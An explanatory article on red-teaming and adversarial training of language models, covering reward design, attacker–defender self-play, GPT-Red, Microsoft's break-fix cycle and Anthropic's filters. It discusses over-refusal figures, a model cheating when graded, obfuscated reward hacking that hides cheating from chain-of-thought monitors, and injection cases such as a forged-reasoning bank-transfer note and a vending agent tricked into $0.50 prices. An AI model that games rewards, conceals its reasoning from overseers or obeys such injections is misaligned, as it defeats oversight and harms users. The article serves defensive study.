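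When a judge gives a rating instead of a pass or fail, exact ties are rare, but small differences can have too much influence. Because the formula divides by the spread, ratings of 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.97 produce almost exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0. A difference of 0.01, which may be only noise in the judge, can affect training as much as the difference between leaking an invoice and protecting it.

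### Why the task has to count

In the first section's example, the assistant earned its reward only if Maria also got her summary. Suppose the developer drops that condition. In three runs, the assistant forwards the invoice and earns 0. In the fourth, it refuses to open Maria's mail and earns 1. That refusal has an advantage of +1.73, so the update makes such refusals more common.

Wallace and colleagues therefore also reward GPT-Red's defenders for finishing the original task. In the example, the refusal would then earn 0 like the other three runs, and the model would learn nothing until a run both resisted the attack and produced the summary. The requirement prevents over-refusal, but it also makes success rarer early in training, when it may matter most for learning.

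Tan and colleagues get around this with a three-level reward: −1 for an unsafe reply, 0 for a plain refusal, and 1 for a safe and helpful reply. Early in training, a group of four replies might score 0, −1, −1 and −1. The refusal is the best of the four, so its advantage is +1.73 and training encourages it. Later, when most replies are safe and helpful, a group might score 1, 1, 1 and 0. The refusal's advantage is then −1.73, so training discourages it.

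With this reward, the success rate of attacks on the team's largest defender, a 14-billion-parameter model, fell from 31.5% to 4.6% on the JailbreakBench test set after ten rounds. The model's scores on mathematics, science and programming hardly changed, although the team trained it on no ordinary tasks. Tan and colleagues suggest that the reward for helpfulness explains this. However, those tests don't measure over-refusal, since few models refuse questions like these.

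Another approach is to mix in harmless requests. AdvGRPO includes both attacks and ordinary requests in each batch, and rewards the defender for making its replies to attacks less harmful and its replies to ordinary requests more helpful. A defender that refuses everything therefore does well only on the attacks. IH-Challenge also has the attacker rewrite harmless requests to look forbidden. In one task, the trusted message gives the model a password and says it isn't confidential, so the model fails if it refuses to reveal it. Success on such tasks rose from 79% to 100%. On similar tasks from an outside test called TensorTrust, it fell from 91% to 90%, so the training had mostly taught the model to handle the kind of trick question it practised on.

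### Training attacker and defender together

In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025), Mickel Liu and colleagues had a single model alternate between attacker and defender. In their method, Self-RedTeam, whatever one role gains, the other loses.

The paper gives a theoretical argument that this design makes the defender answer every prompt safely if training reaches a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither side can do better by changing only its own strategy. If some prompt still drew an unsafe reply, the attacker could gain by sending it more often, or the defender could gain by refusing it. The reasoning is sound, but real training is not guaranteed to reach an equilibrium. An attacker that keeps using a few kinds of prompt may never find the one that would work. "Safely" also means only that the judge considers the reply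 safe.

AdvGame (Paulus et al., 2025) trains two separate models on preference pairs, much as SEAS does. It reports that group-relative rewards were unstable when both models were learning. Bullwinkel and colleagues got these rewards to work by training the attacker first, then alternating between attacker and defender updates every ten steps. When both models started from scratch, the defender pulled ahead because deflecting weak attacks is easier than inventing strong ones. Almost every attack then failed, so most groups of replies would have received nearly equal rewards.

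Removing a model's safety training was not enough to make it a strong attacker. Against GPT-4.1, models that would no longer refuse to write attacks succeeded on 12% to 55% of HarmBench requests, while the best attacker trained with AdvGRPO succeeded on 91%.

The next table compares defenders that started as the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. The first three columns of figures give the share of attacks that drew a harmful reply, so lower is better. The last two give the share of harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model did not refuse, so higher is better. "DAN" is a collection of jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character who can "do anything now".

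| Defender | HarmBench | WildJailbreak | DAN | WildJailbreak, harmless | XSTest, harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety training added | 18.8% | 85.9% | 39.3% | 99.2% | 95.6% |
| Self-RedTeam | 16.8% | 41.1% | 36.6% | 98.4% | 82.8% |
| AdvGame | 4.7% | 8.5% | 10.3% | 94.4% | 81.2% |
| AdvGRPO, 7B attacker | 8.1% | 31.7% | 25.7% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| AdvGRPO, 14B attacker | 4.7% | 21.2% | 24.0% | 88.8% | 93.6% |

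AdvGame's defender resists attacks best but refuses nearly one in five of the harmless XSTest requests. AdvGRPO's defenders refuse far fewer of those requests but let more attacks through. The larger attacker produced a safer defender, but that defender also refused more of the harmless WildJailbreak requests. No method is best on every measure, so a developer has to decide how many more refusals to accept for a given reduction in harm. Bullwinkel and colleagues took the figures for the rival methods from the AdvGame paper rather than rerunning them.

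They also removed parts of their method one at a time. Without the attacker's head start, the average success rate on WildJailbreak rose from 22% to 32%. Each average comes from only three runs, and the runs without the head start varied so much that the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

Joint training did not prevent mode collapse. AdvGRPO's attacker settled on a narrow set of framings, which may explain why its defenders did poorly on DAN, a style of jailbreak that rarely or never appeared in their training. The team tried two recent remedies that keep a model's choice of tokens more random. One improved variety slightly but was hard to tune, and the other left the main strategy unchanged. More random wording is apparently not enough to produce new strategies, which fits what Wen and colleagues found with their diversity rewards. Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest rewarding new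 strategies directly, or adding jailbreaks from outside sources to the defender's training.

### When the reward model fails too

If a reward model scores a harmful reply as good, reinforcement learning makes that reply more common. Most automated red-teaming attacks only the main model, so it would find the problem after training, if at all. *ARES* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), from Amazon and Stony Brook University, attacks the main model and its reward model at the same time.

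Their attacker builds each prompt from a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. In one example, a digital forensics expert asks for help making a convincing fake video to show a jury. The attacker also writes a harmful reply and a safe reply to its own prompt. The main model then answers the prompt, and a separate judge model rates how harmful that answer is. The reward model scores the two prepared replies.

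When the main model gives a harmful answer and the reward model correctly scores it low, ordinary reinforcement learning can fix the failure. In other cases the main model answers safely, but the reward model gives the prepared harmful reply a high score, so future training could introduce a new failure. The worst case is a harmful answer from the main model that the reward model scores high, because nothing in the training process would then correct it.

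When an attack succeeds, the program multiplies the weights of the attack's components by up to 1.4, which makes it more likely to use them again. Half of the possible increase depends on how harmful the answer was and half on how highly the reward model scored it, so the search moves towards cases where both models fail. A cap on each weight keeps the program from choosing any one component too often.

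Liang and colleagues repair the reward model before the main model, because the main model would otherwise learn from flawed scores. They first fine-tune the reward model on pairs of harmful and safe replies from the cases it got wrong. They add general examples of helpfulness and examples of harmless requests that models tend to refuse, so that the reward model doesn't simply favour refusals. They then use the repaired reward model to train the main model on the prompts it had failed on.

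Liang and colleagues report that ARES made the main model considerably safer while preserving its abilities. That model had only 1.7 billion parameters, so the result may not hold for much larger ones. ARES also relies on its judge to detect harmful answers. If the judge and the reward model miss the same kind of harmful answer, which is plausible when both were trained on similar data, those failures never enter the repair set.

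Program-checked rewards can also train bad behavior if the programs are flawed. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes an experiment by Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), who trained a version of Claude on the worst graded tasks they could find, many of them broken or impossible. The model, "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on graded tasks. It still refused to help with a terrorist plot when an ordinary user asked, but the researchers could get it to misbehave in such situations too by telling it that it would be graded and making the grader visible. Safety training consists of graded tasks, so a model that has learned to cheat when graded could cheat there too.

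### Penalising what the model writes to itself

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they reply, and it often includes explicit plans to cheat. Developers use other models to monitor this text. They may be tempted to also penalise a reasoning model whenever its chain of thought mentions cheating.

OpenAI tried this in an experiment in 2025. According to ZME Science's *A New Study Reveals AI Is Hiding Its True Intent*, the model cheated less at first and its reasoning looked cleaner, but then it went on cheating without mentioning it. OpenAI called this obfuscated reward hacking.

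Suppose a model earns a reward of 1 for taking a shortcut on a programming task and 0.4 on average for an honest attempt, with a penalty of 0.5 if its reasoning mentions the shortcut. Taking the shortcut then earns 0.5 if the model mentions it and 1 if it doesn't. Training therefore favours taking the shortcut without mentioning it, and a developer who judged the model by its reasoning alone would think the penalty was working.

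Companies have also accidentally exposed their models' reasoning to the reward function. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that a technical error exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's chains of thought to the reward function. The same error had already affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 without anyone noticing. OpenAI found that its graders had been able to read the reasoning of recent models during some of their training.

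The accidents at OpenAI may have done less damage than the penalty in its experiment. OpenAI concluded that exposing its models' reasoning to graders had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring, and Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with its analysis. A likely reason is that the experiment put direct pressure on the reasoning, while a grader that merely has access to the reasoning may give it little weight. But the exposure was unintended, and a company can't control how much damage an accident does.

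The usual precaution is to keep the model's reasoning away from whatever supplies the reward, as OpenAI did in deliberative alignment. The blogger thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google's safety report on that model, which says the company avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. The drawback is that the failures the monitors catch would make useful training data. Google does use the monitors to find and fix flaws in its training tasks, which removes the opportunity to cheat and doesn't penalise the model for mentioning it.

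In *Verbalize Chain of Thought Reasoning*, Turpin, Arditi and colleagues fine-tuned models to acknowledge when a hint had influenced their answer, before any reinforcement learning. The hints pointed to a wrong answer, for example by remarking that a Stanford professor favours it. The researchers then ran reinforcement learning on tasks that rewarded the wrong answer suggested by a new kind of hint. Afterwards, 6% of replies exploited a hint without admitting it, compared with 88% for models that had skipped the fine-tuning. When models were instead trained to resist the hints, the figure was 99%. The fine-tuning worked mainly by getting models to admit to cheating, so a developer would still have to fix the reward that encouraged it.

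## How do companies run the cycle of finding and fixing?

Once a company has a set of attacks, the training methods in the previous section can make a model safer. The company still has to decide when to look for attacks, who should see the results, and whether to retrain the model or fix the problem another way. Retraining takes time and can make a model worse at other things. A company can often add a safeguard outside the model sooner, such as an input filter or a rule that users must confirm payments. OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic all use both retraining and outside safeguards, but in different proportions.

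### The Atlas update of December 2025

Atlas is OpenAI's web browser. In its agent mode, ChatGPT reads pages, clicks and types inside the user's browser. On 22 December 2025, OpenAI announced a security update for this agent in response to a new class of prompt injection that its own automated attacker had found.

The attacker was a language model that OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to write injections that would make the browser agent do something harmful. While still reasoning about an attack, it could send a draft to a simulator, which ran the agent as if the agent had come across the text and returned its full reasoning and actions. The attacker often revised and retested the draft several times before submitting a final version. OpenAI doesn't show the agent's reasoning to users, so an outside attacker would have had to guess why a draft failed.

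Some of the harmful goals, such as a bank transfer, take many steps, and an attack gets no reward until the last step succeeds. OpenAI chose reinforcement learning partly because it can work with rewards that come late and rarely. The simulator probably helped too, since the agent's actions would show how far a failed attack had got. According to OpenAI, the trained attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. The attacker also used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports.

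OpenAI illustrated this with the resignation letter from the first section. The agent treated the planted email as authoritative, resigned on the user's behalf, and never wrote the out-of-office reply the user had asked for.

OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against its best automated attacker, giving priority to attacks that still worked, and released that version to all Atlas users. It also strengthened the safeguards around the agent. Records of successful attacks can reveal weaknesses in monitoring or in the safety instructions that OpenAI places in the model's context, which the company can fix without changing the model. If OpenAI sees criminals using a new technique, it can imitate that technique and put it through the same process.

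The announcement doesn't include success rates from before or after the update, what made the class of attack new, or how long the repair took, so readers can't judge how well the procedure worked. OpenAI expects that prompt injection will probably never be fully solved. It advised users to keep the agent logged out of their accounts where possible, check its confirmation requests carefully, and avoid broad instructions such as telling it to take whatever action their emails need.

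### From one product to every release

The Atlas update repaired a product that people were already using. OpenAI has since made automated attacks a regular part of training, so a model can be trained against new attacks before it has any users. According to OpenAI's announcement of GPT-Red, the company built a series of increasingly strong attackers in the six months before July 2026 and used them to train every production model since GPT-5.3. GPT-Red is the latest in this series.

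A person still has to act on some findings, especially when the target is a live system. GPT-Red attacked one such system, a vending machine in OpenAI's office run by an AI agent from Andon Labs. It first received a description of the system and practised on a simulated copy, where it could see which tools the agent used. On the real machine, it got the agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to order a new item worth more than $100 and offer it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

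OpenAI disclosed these flaws, and new safeguards were being tested when it published the results in July. The system allowed no price below $0.50, and this fixed limit held even after the agent failed. A higher minimum for expensive items would have reduced the loss without retraining.

### Microsoft's break-fix cycle

Microsoft described its version of the process in 2024, after releasing a family of small language models called Phi-3. Microsoft's *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) sets out a "break-fix" cycle with five stages:

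1. The developers assemble safety data.
2. They train the model on it, along with ordinary data.
3. They run safety and quality tests to choose the most promising versions.
4. Microsoft's AI Red Team, which works independently of the developers, attacks those versions.
5. The developers use the results to decide what the next round of safety data should cover.

The red team imitated two kinds of user. A "low-skilled" adversary simply asked for harmful content, while an "intermediate" one used public jailbreaks or simple encodings. PyRIT, the toolkit described earlier, automated much of the work and used GPT-4 as the attacker in some of the longer conversations. People ran the Crescendo-style attacks by hand and corrected PyRIT's scores where necessary.

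After several rounds, the models produced 75% less harmful content on average in response to a set of the red team's prompts. This is good evidence that the cycle repaired known failures, but weaker evidence about new attacks, because the same team's findings had guided the training. The smallest Phi-3 model also refused 23% of the harmless prompts in the XSTest benchmark, compared with 2% for Meta's Llama 3 8B, and failed to refuse a quarter of the harmful ones. Its successor Phi-3.5-MoE remained vulnerable to role play over several messages in all four languages the red team tried.

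*MAI-Thinking-1* (2026), Microsoft AI's technical report on a much larger model, describes fifteen rounds of testing in which safety researchers and recruited annotators attacked successive versions of the model. They worked through more than 2,170 scenarios, each five to ten conversation turns long. Six attack patterns recurred across testers and versions, including fictional framing, false professional credentials, and repeated requests to expand an answer that the model had at first hedged.

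Microsoft AI concluded that the lasting weakness was these patterns rather than particular prompts. It now uses them as a checklist when it collects training prompts and writes rubrics for judges. For example, human testers often got the model to produce self-harm content by presenting the request as fiction. The developers turned those cases into a small set of examples, expanded it to get enough data for training, and used the results in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

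Attack success fell by about 22% across the categories Microsoft AI had prioritized. It fell by about 44% for jailbreaks, 43% for hate and fairness, 30% for child safety and 20% for mental health. The overall figure is close to the lowest of these four, so either mental health attacks made up most of the total or categories not listed here improved less.

Microsoft's AI Red Team and outside firms then tested the model independently and found it vulnerable to TAP, the search method that develops several versions of a prompt at once. In response, the developers built an automated pipeline to produce training data. It generated harmful scenarios, rewrote them with known attack templates, and refined them with a TAP-like search until they reliably broke the current model.

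Microsoft AI reports a large reduction in TAP's success but gives no figure. In its internal jailbreak tests, adaptive attacks, including TAP, still succeeded against MAI-Thinking-1 on 26.8% of prompts, compared with 4.4% for simple one-step rewrites. The same adaptive attacks succeeded on 25% to 32% of prompts against models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Microsoft AI had trained MAI-Thinking-1 on attacks of this kind, so an unfamiliar method might succeed more often.

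The independent testers also found content that the model reliably refused to produce in English but would produce in Yoruba, Khmer, Amharic and other languages. The developers translated their most effective English attacks into those languages and added them to the training data. This closed much of the gap, though Microsoft AI says less common languages still need work. The company's internal red-teaming left out tool use and images, so it did not cover the kind of attack that prompted the Atlas update.

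### Which Microsoft products get a red team

Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) indicates how selective expert testing is. Between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features went through review before release. More than 450 cases went through a stricter "Sensitive Uses" review, for systems that could affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause serious injury, or restrict human rights. The AI Red Team carried out just over 100 operations in 2025, about 1.5 times as many as in 2024.

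These periods differ, and one operation might cover several products, but the red team evidently attacks only a small share of what Microsoft releases. It concentrates on new technologies that could have a large impact. Product teams and central automated tests cover the rest. For the most capable models, Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) bases the red-teaming targets on a ranking of possible disasters.

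Microsoft makes many of its fixes outside the model. With the image generator MAI-Image-1, testers first attacked the model without filters, then turned the filters on and looked for what still got through. They added detectors for some of those cases. They also found that a request for people on a trampoline could produce images of children the user hadn't mentioned, so they made the filter more sensitive. The filter then also blocked some harmless images, which Microsoft accepted for the sake of child safety.

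Copilot Cowork, an agent that can send emails and manage calendars, asks for approval before it sends or changes anything unless the user's original instructions gave permission. A rule like this might have stopped Maria's assistant from forwarding her invoice even after the hidden instruction had fooled it, but only if Maria had read the request before responding.

### Anthropic's layers of filters

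Anthropic relies heavily on filters for its most capable models. Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model, but Fable has stricter safeguards and is open to everyone. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, classifiers checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and copying the model's abilities. Requests that triggered a classifier went to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) says this happened in less than 5% of sessions on average.

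Anthropic's red team and outsiders in a bug bounty, which pays people for reporting flaws, had tested these safeguards for more than 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that works across many kinds of forbidden request. Shortly after the launch, an outside hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that the company replied that this was not a real jailbreak. The public can't easily settle such disputes, because a developer and a hacker can define success differently.

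In another case, a jailbreak technique prompted US export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic responded with a new classifier. According to *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026), the classifier blocks that technique in over 99% of cases. It came on 1 July, about three weeks after the models launched, which shows how quickly a company can change a filter. But the figure applies only to a known technique, and the underlying model may still answer harmful requests that get past the filter.

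Filters also stop legitimate requests. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model. Anthropic has been reducing such errors. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic says the newer model's safeguards are equally robust.

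Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports separate prompt injection tests for coding, computer use and browsing. Anthropic uses attackers that adapt to the model, outside red-teamers and a live bug bounty. The card also covers an automated audit of the model's general behaviour, beyond its responses to attacks.

Google uses its own automated attackers on Gemini and trains the model on what they find. The next section covers the results. Researchers at Meta and Amazon have also published methods for finding and repairing failures, including MART, Rainbow Teaming and ARES. But those papers report experiments. They don't establish which attacks Meta or Amazon runs before a release, or who must act on a bad result, so they don't allow the kind of comparison that the Microsoft and OpenAI documents do.

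### Why trained attackers stay inside

OpenAI keeps GPT-Red separate from the models it releases. The Next Web's *OpenAI built an AI super-hacker to break its own models* reports that the company considers GPT-Red too dangerous to share. The danger is plausible because OpenAI trained GPT-Red to break models, including its own older ones, and some of those may still run in other companies' products. If GPT-Red became public, criminals could use it immediately, while those companies would need time to update their products. Secrecy may also benefit OpenAI commercially, since a rival could use GPT-Red to improve its own models, but OpenAI does not give that as a reason.

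Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-Red or repeat OpenAI's tests, so they can't tell whether a new model resists attacks in general or mainly GPT-Red's. Testing with a weaker attacker could mislead them, because a model that resists an early attacker may still fail against a later one, as in the SEAS experiment. Small developers have to build their own attackers or rely on public tools.

OpenAI's *Red teaming* documentation points outside developers to Promptfoo, an open-source testing tool, and describes a service for testing code and other assets. Users may submit only what they own or have permission to test, and they need OpenAI's written consent to look for flaws in anyone else's code. These tools help a company check its own application, but they don't let it study GPT-Red.

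Restrictions on ordinary models can also hinder safety research. For Fable 5, Anthropic listed red-teaming, penetration testing and bug bounties among the activities to block, because security professionals and criminals use the same steps. Organisations can apply for access to Mythos (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), but Anthropic decides who qualifies.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it had also planned to secretly give worse answers to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models. Critics objected that academics could no longer trust their measurements of the model. Anthropic soon agreed to switch such users openly to Opus 4.8 instead.

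### Microsoft's External Red Team Alliance

In July 2026, Microsoft announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA) to bring more outsiders into its testing. The announcement, *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, argues that finding some of the most serious failures requires knowledge of a language, region or specialist subject that no single company has. The gaps in Yoruba and Khmer are a good example.

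The alliance has two parts. In the first, Microsoft gave money to 18 university labs on six continents, with no conditions on what they research. The labs study, among other things, how attackers could manipulate AI systems and how AI could help defenders. In the second part, Microsoft is building a network of specialists who can take part directly in its red-teaming.

The gifts are small. NYU's Alignment Research Group received $25,000 (NYU, 2026), and *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) gives the same figure for a lab at the University of Washington. If all 18 labs received that amount, the total would be $450,000. The lack of conditions protects the researchers' independence, but means the money doesn't guarantee any tests of Microsoft's models. The specialist network is more likely to affect products, although Microsoft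 will presumably choose both the specialists and the targets.

Microsoft also pays for outside testing. Over the past year it worked with ten firms with general red-teaming expertise, and with eight firms and government institutes that specialise in severe risks such as biological weapons. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) describes work with the US government on shared datasets and more repeatable methods for adversarial testing.

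### What outsiders can check

Outsiders can start with system cards and technical reports, but these vary widely in how much they disclose. The report on MAI-Thinking-1 gives the number of scenarios and what the testers left out. Microsoft AI's *MAI Thinking 1 Model Card* refers readers to that report for its evaluations and has "The provider has not supplied this information" where the acceptable use policy should be.

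In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi complains that readers of Anthropic's long system cards can't tell what result would have crossed one of the company's risk thresholds. In the biology tests, for example, the new model did somewhat better than the old one, and Anthropic judged that the increase was not enough to matter. That may well be right, and thezvi agrees with the decision, but readers can't check the judgement because the threshold isn't stated.

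Researchers can also attack a released model themselves. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 with four families of automated jailbreak and 7,826 harmful requests. Three judge models reviewed every apparent success. Both models resisted most attacks, but the overall averages understated the remaining weaknesses. Tests like this don't depend on the company's word, but they do have to account for its filters. Fable 5 passes some requests to Opus 4.8, so researchers need to record which model answered.

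The UK AI Security Institute, the evaluation organisation METR and a firm called Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release. They could look for problems while Anthropic still had time to fix them, which a researcher with an ordinary account can't do.

Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to conduct and document adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk." The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. It doesn't set a minimum number of attacks or a maximum rate at which they may succeed. Developers must give their technical documentation to regulators on request but don't have to publish it, so the public still depends mainly on what companies choose to release.

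The United States has taken a voluntary approach. In September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the Trump administration's term for AI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of oversight:

1. Controls inside the company monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended.
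2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of them.

In early December, the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* adds that the controls should ensure that models don't access computer systems in unexpected ways. This is a response to incidents, disclosed by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, in which models reached beyond their test environments.

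If a company allowed it, the auditors could, for instance, run its private attacker on its premises without receiving a copy, which outside researchers can't do. But the accord does not appear to require this, and checking that a company has controls is much easier than trying to break its models. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also points out that the auditors have no deadline to finish their work. Under the accord, their reports go to the board committee, and none of the agreed dates is for publication.

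### Is it security theatre?

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), Michael Feffer and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University argued that using red-teaming as an answer to every concern about AI safety "verges on security theater", which reassures the public without protecting it. They accepted that companies might use red-teaming effectively in private, but objected that the term had become too vague to build rules on. A 2023 US executive order mentioned red-teaming eight times but did not specify who should attack a model, with what resources, or what should happen if an attack succeeded.

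Their evidence came from six public cases, including GPT-4, Bing Chat and two versions of Claude. Specific harmful examples were published in only three cases, and a full set of attacks, 38,961 in all, in only one. Some testers with limited time kept returning to subjects where the model failed easily, so subjects where failures were harder to find might have gone untested.

Feffer and colleagues proposed a list of questions that anyone running a red-teaming exercise should answer. The questions include which version of the model the testers attacked, what the attacker could do, how much time and computing power the testers had, how much risk is acceptable, who must repair the failures, and how the company will check the repair.

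Companies now answer some of these questions much better. OpenAI has published detailed rules for what GPT-Red may see and change. Microsoft AI reports how many scenarios its testers tried, which subjects they left out, and how far attack success fell after the fixes. The Atlas update also seems to have been a substantive change, since a specific discovery led OpenAI to give every user a new model, though it published no figures showing how much safer that model was.

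Companies still have no common standard for reporting red-teaming results. OpenAI reports success rates against GPT-Red, Microsoft AI reports percentage reductions, and Anthropic reports 1,000 hours without a universal jailbreak. Nobody can use these figures to decide which company's model is safest. Even a shared format might not be enough, because Microsoft's own researchers have found serious flaws in common red-teaming measures and in the use of language models as judges.

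Companies still largely decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. European regulators can examine a company's testing, but the AI Act doesn't set a success rate at which an attack should block a release. The dates agreed under the White House accord don't require companies to delay a model that fails its tests.

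## Do the trained models resist new attacks?

GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, was the first model trained on attacks from the finished GPT-Red. In OpenAI's tests, it resisted new prompt injections far better than the company's earlier models, but the published failure rates range from zero to almost 50%. Most of that variation comes from how OpenAI chose and counted the attacks, and some from how unfamiliar the attacks were.

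### One model, six results

GPT-5.6 comes in three versions. Sol is the most capable, and Terra and Luna are cheaper. The first two results in the table are for Sol. OpenAI added them to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) in August, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) gives the exact figures. The third result comes from MIT Technology Review's *Meet GPT-Red*, and Wallace and colleagues report the rest.

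| Result for GPT-5.6 | Share of what | Who wrote the attacks | What was new to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% succeeded | All attempts at direct injection | GPT-Red, adjusting to GPT-5.6 | The test environments |
| 3.77% succeeded | All attempts at indirect injection | GPT-Red, adjusting to GPT-5.6 | The scenarios, from a 2025 contest |
| Fewer than 23% succeeded | A chosen set of attacks | GPT-Red (some of its strongest) | Not stated |
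| Just over 50% to 89% resisted | Attacks in several held-out sets | GPT-Red, earlier | The attacks, the dataset or the whole domain |
| 95.9% resisted | A set of fake chain-of-thought attacks | An attacker that specialised in them | Probably the wording but not the trick |
| All resisted | A set of indirect injections | People, in the 2025 contest | The attacks |

The rates of 0.05% and 3.77% count every message that GPT-Red sent to the model, including rough drafts and probes, so the share of scenarios that GPT-Red eventually broke could be much higher. The held-out attacks include no such drafts because OpenAI selected attacks that had already worked on some model. Failure rates should therefore be higher on the held-out attacks, even if the model is equally robust in both tests.

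Better grading probably also lowered the attacker's success rate for direct injections. OpenAI used an updated set of environments with fewer ambiguous rules, so its attacker had fewer chances to win on a technicality. The attacker had previously won this way by asking for a reply in Chinese.

The perfect score against human attacks is limited evidence that the model resists new ones, because the contestants wrote those attacks in 2025 for older models and could not adjust them to GPT-5.6.

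### What OpenAI kept out of training

To create a set of difficult attacks, Wallace and colleagues measured how often each of GPT-Red's attacks worked over several trials against a defender. They then trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. But both halves came from the same attacker working on the same kinds of task, so the test attacks, though stronger, were not necessarily different in kind. Some attacks may also have reached the stronger half by luck, and those would do worse on a second try against any model.

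Two other tests required more generalisation. For the first, the team kept one whole dataset, with its own tasks and scenarios, out of training in each broad area, such as web search or function calling (using outside programs). For the second, it left agentic coding out of training entirely. Agentic coding involves editing files, working with code repositories and running commands, so a successful injection can do a lot of damage.

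On these held-out sets, GPT-5.6's success rate ranged from just over 50% to 89%. In GPT-Red's training environments, a defender succeeds only if it resists the attack and finishes the user's task. If the tests used the same standard, some of the failures were botched tasks rather than successful attacks. Wallace and colleagues say that noisy labels and ambiguous cases sometimes make a perfect score impossible.

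MIT Technology Review reports that attacks that worked more than 90% of the time on GPT-5 worked less than 23% of the time on GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 therefore resisted them more than 77% of the time, which is within the range in the paper. The figure may describe the same stronger half, though neither account confirms it.

All the tests with GPT-Red are limited because it was never trained to beat GPT-5.6. It trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and then wrote attacks for GPT-5.6's training. During the tests, it could still adjust its attacks to GPT-5.6's replies. In the SEAS experiment described earlier, one more round of training nearly doubled an attacker's success against the same target. A successor to GPT-Red that trained against GPT-5.6 would be a much harder test.

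### The fake chain-of-thought attack

GPT-5.6's largest measured improvement was against text that imitates a model's private reasoning. In one example from Wallace and colleagues, a user asks for an agenda for a children's flag-football camp. A web page the model reads contains a passage written as if the model were remembering that the agenda must tell parents to wire their fees to a certain bank account. GPT-5.1 treated this as its own conclusion and included the payment instruction, while GPT-5.6 recognised the passage as an injection and ignored it.

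The researchers collected attacks from an attacker that had specialised in this trick and tried them on both models. GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2% of them and GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9%. OpenAI's announcement describes the same improvement more loosely, as a fall in attack success from over 95% to under 10%.

Outside attackers could have found this weakness too. MIT Technology Review reports that a separate research team came up with a very similar attack at about the same time while looking for flaws in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b.

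The rise from 5.2% to 95.9% between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 can't isolate what GPT-Red contributed. OpenAI released several models between the two, and a more capable model might recognise a forged note without special training. Some of the models in between had also trained on attacks from GPT-Red's precursors. (The paper dates the start of this practice to GPT-5.2, while the announcement dates it to GPT-5.3.)

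To measure GPT-Red's contribution, OpenAI would have to train two copies of GPT-5.6, one with GPT-Red's attacks and one without, and it has published no such comparison. The closest evidence is the small self-play experiment described earlier, in which defenders became more robust when they trained against an attacker that was also learning than when they trained against a frozen one. I think GPT-Red probably helped, but the experiment doesn't show how much.

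### Google's test with fresh attacks

Google has published a clearer comparison of old and new attacks. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin et al., 2025) describes how Google DeepMind attacked Gemini 2.0, trained Gemini 2.5 on the results, and then attacked Gemini 2.5 too.

In the tests, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email or a calendar invitation. The conversation already includes private information, such as a passport number, and the email or invitation contains text meant to make Gemini send that information to the attacker. The attack counts as a success only if Gemini calls the right tool with the right information.

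For each scenario, the team invented 2,000 conversations with different private details. It developed the attacks on some conversations and tested them on others, so a good attack had to work on many users whose conversations the attacker had never seen.

Three automated methods wrote the attacks:

- Actor-critic used one model to propose wordings and another to suggest improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini would comply.
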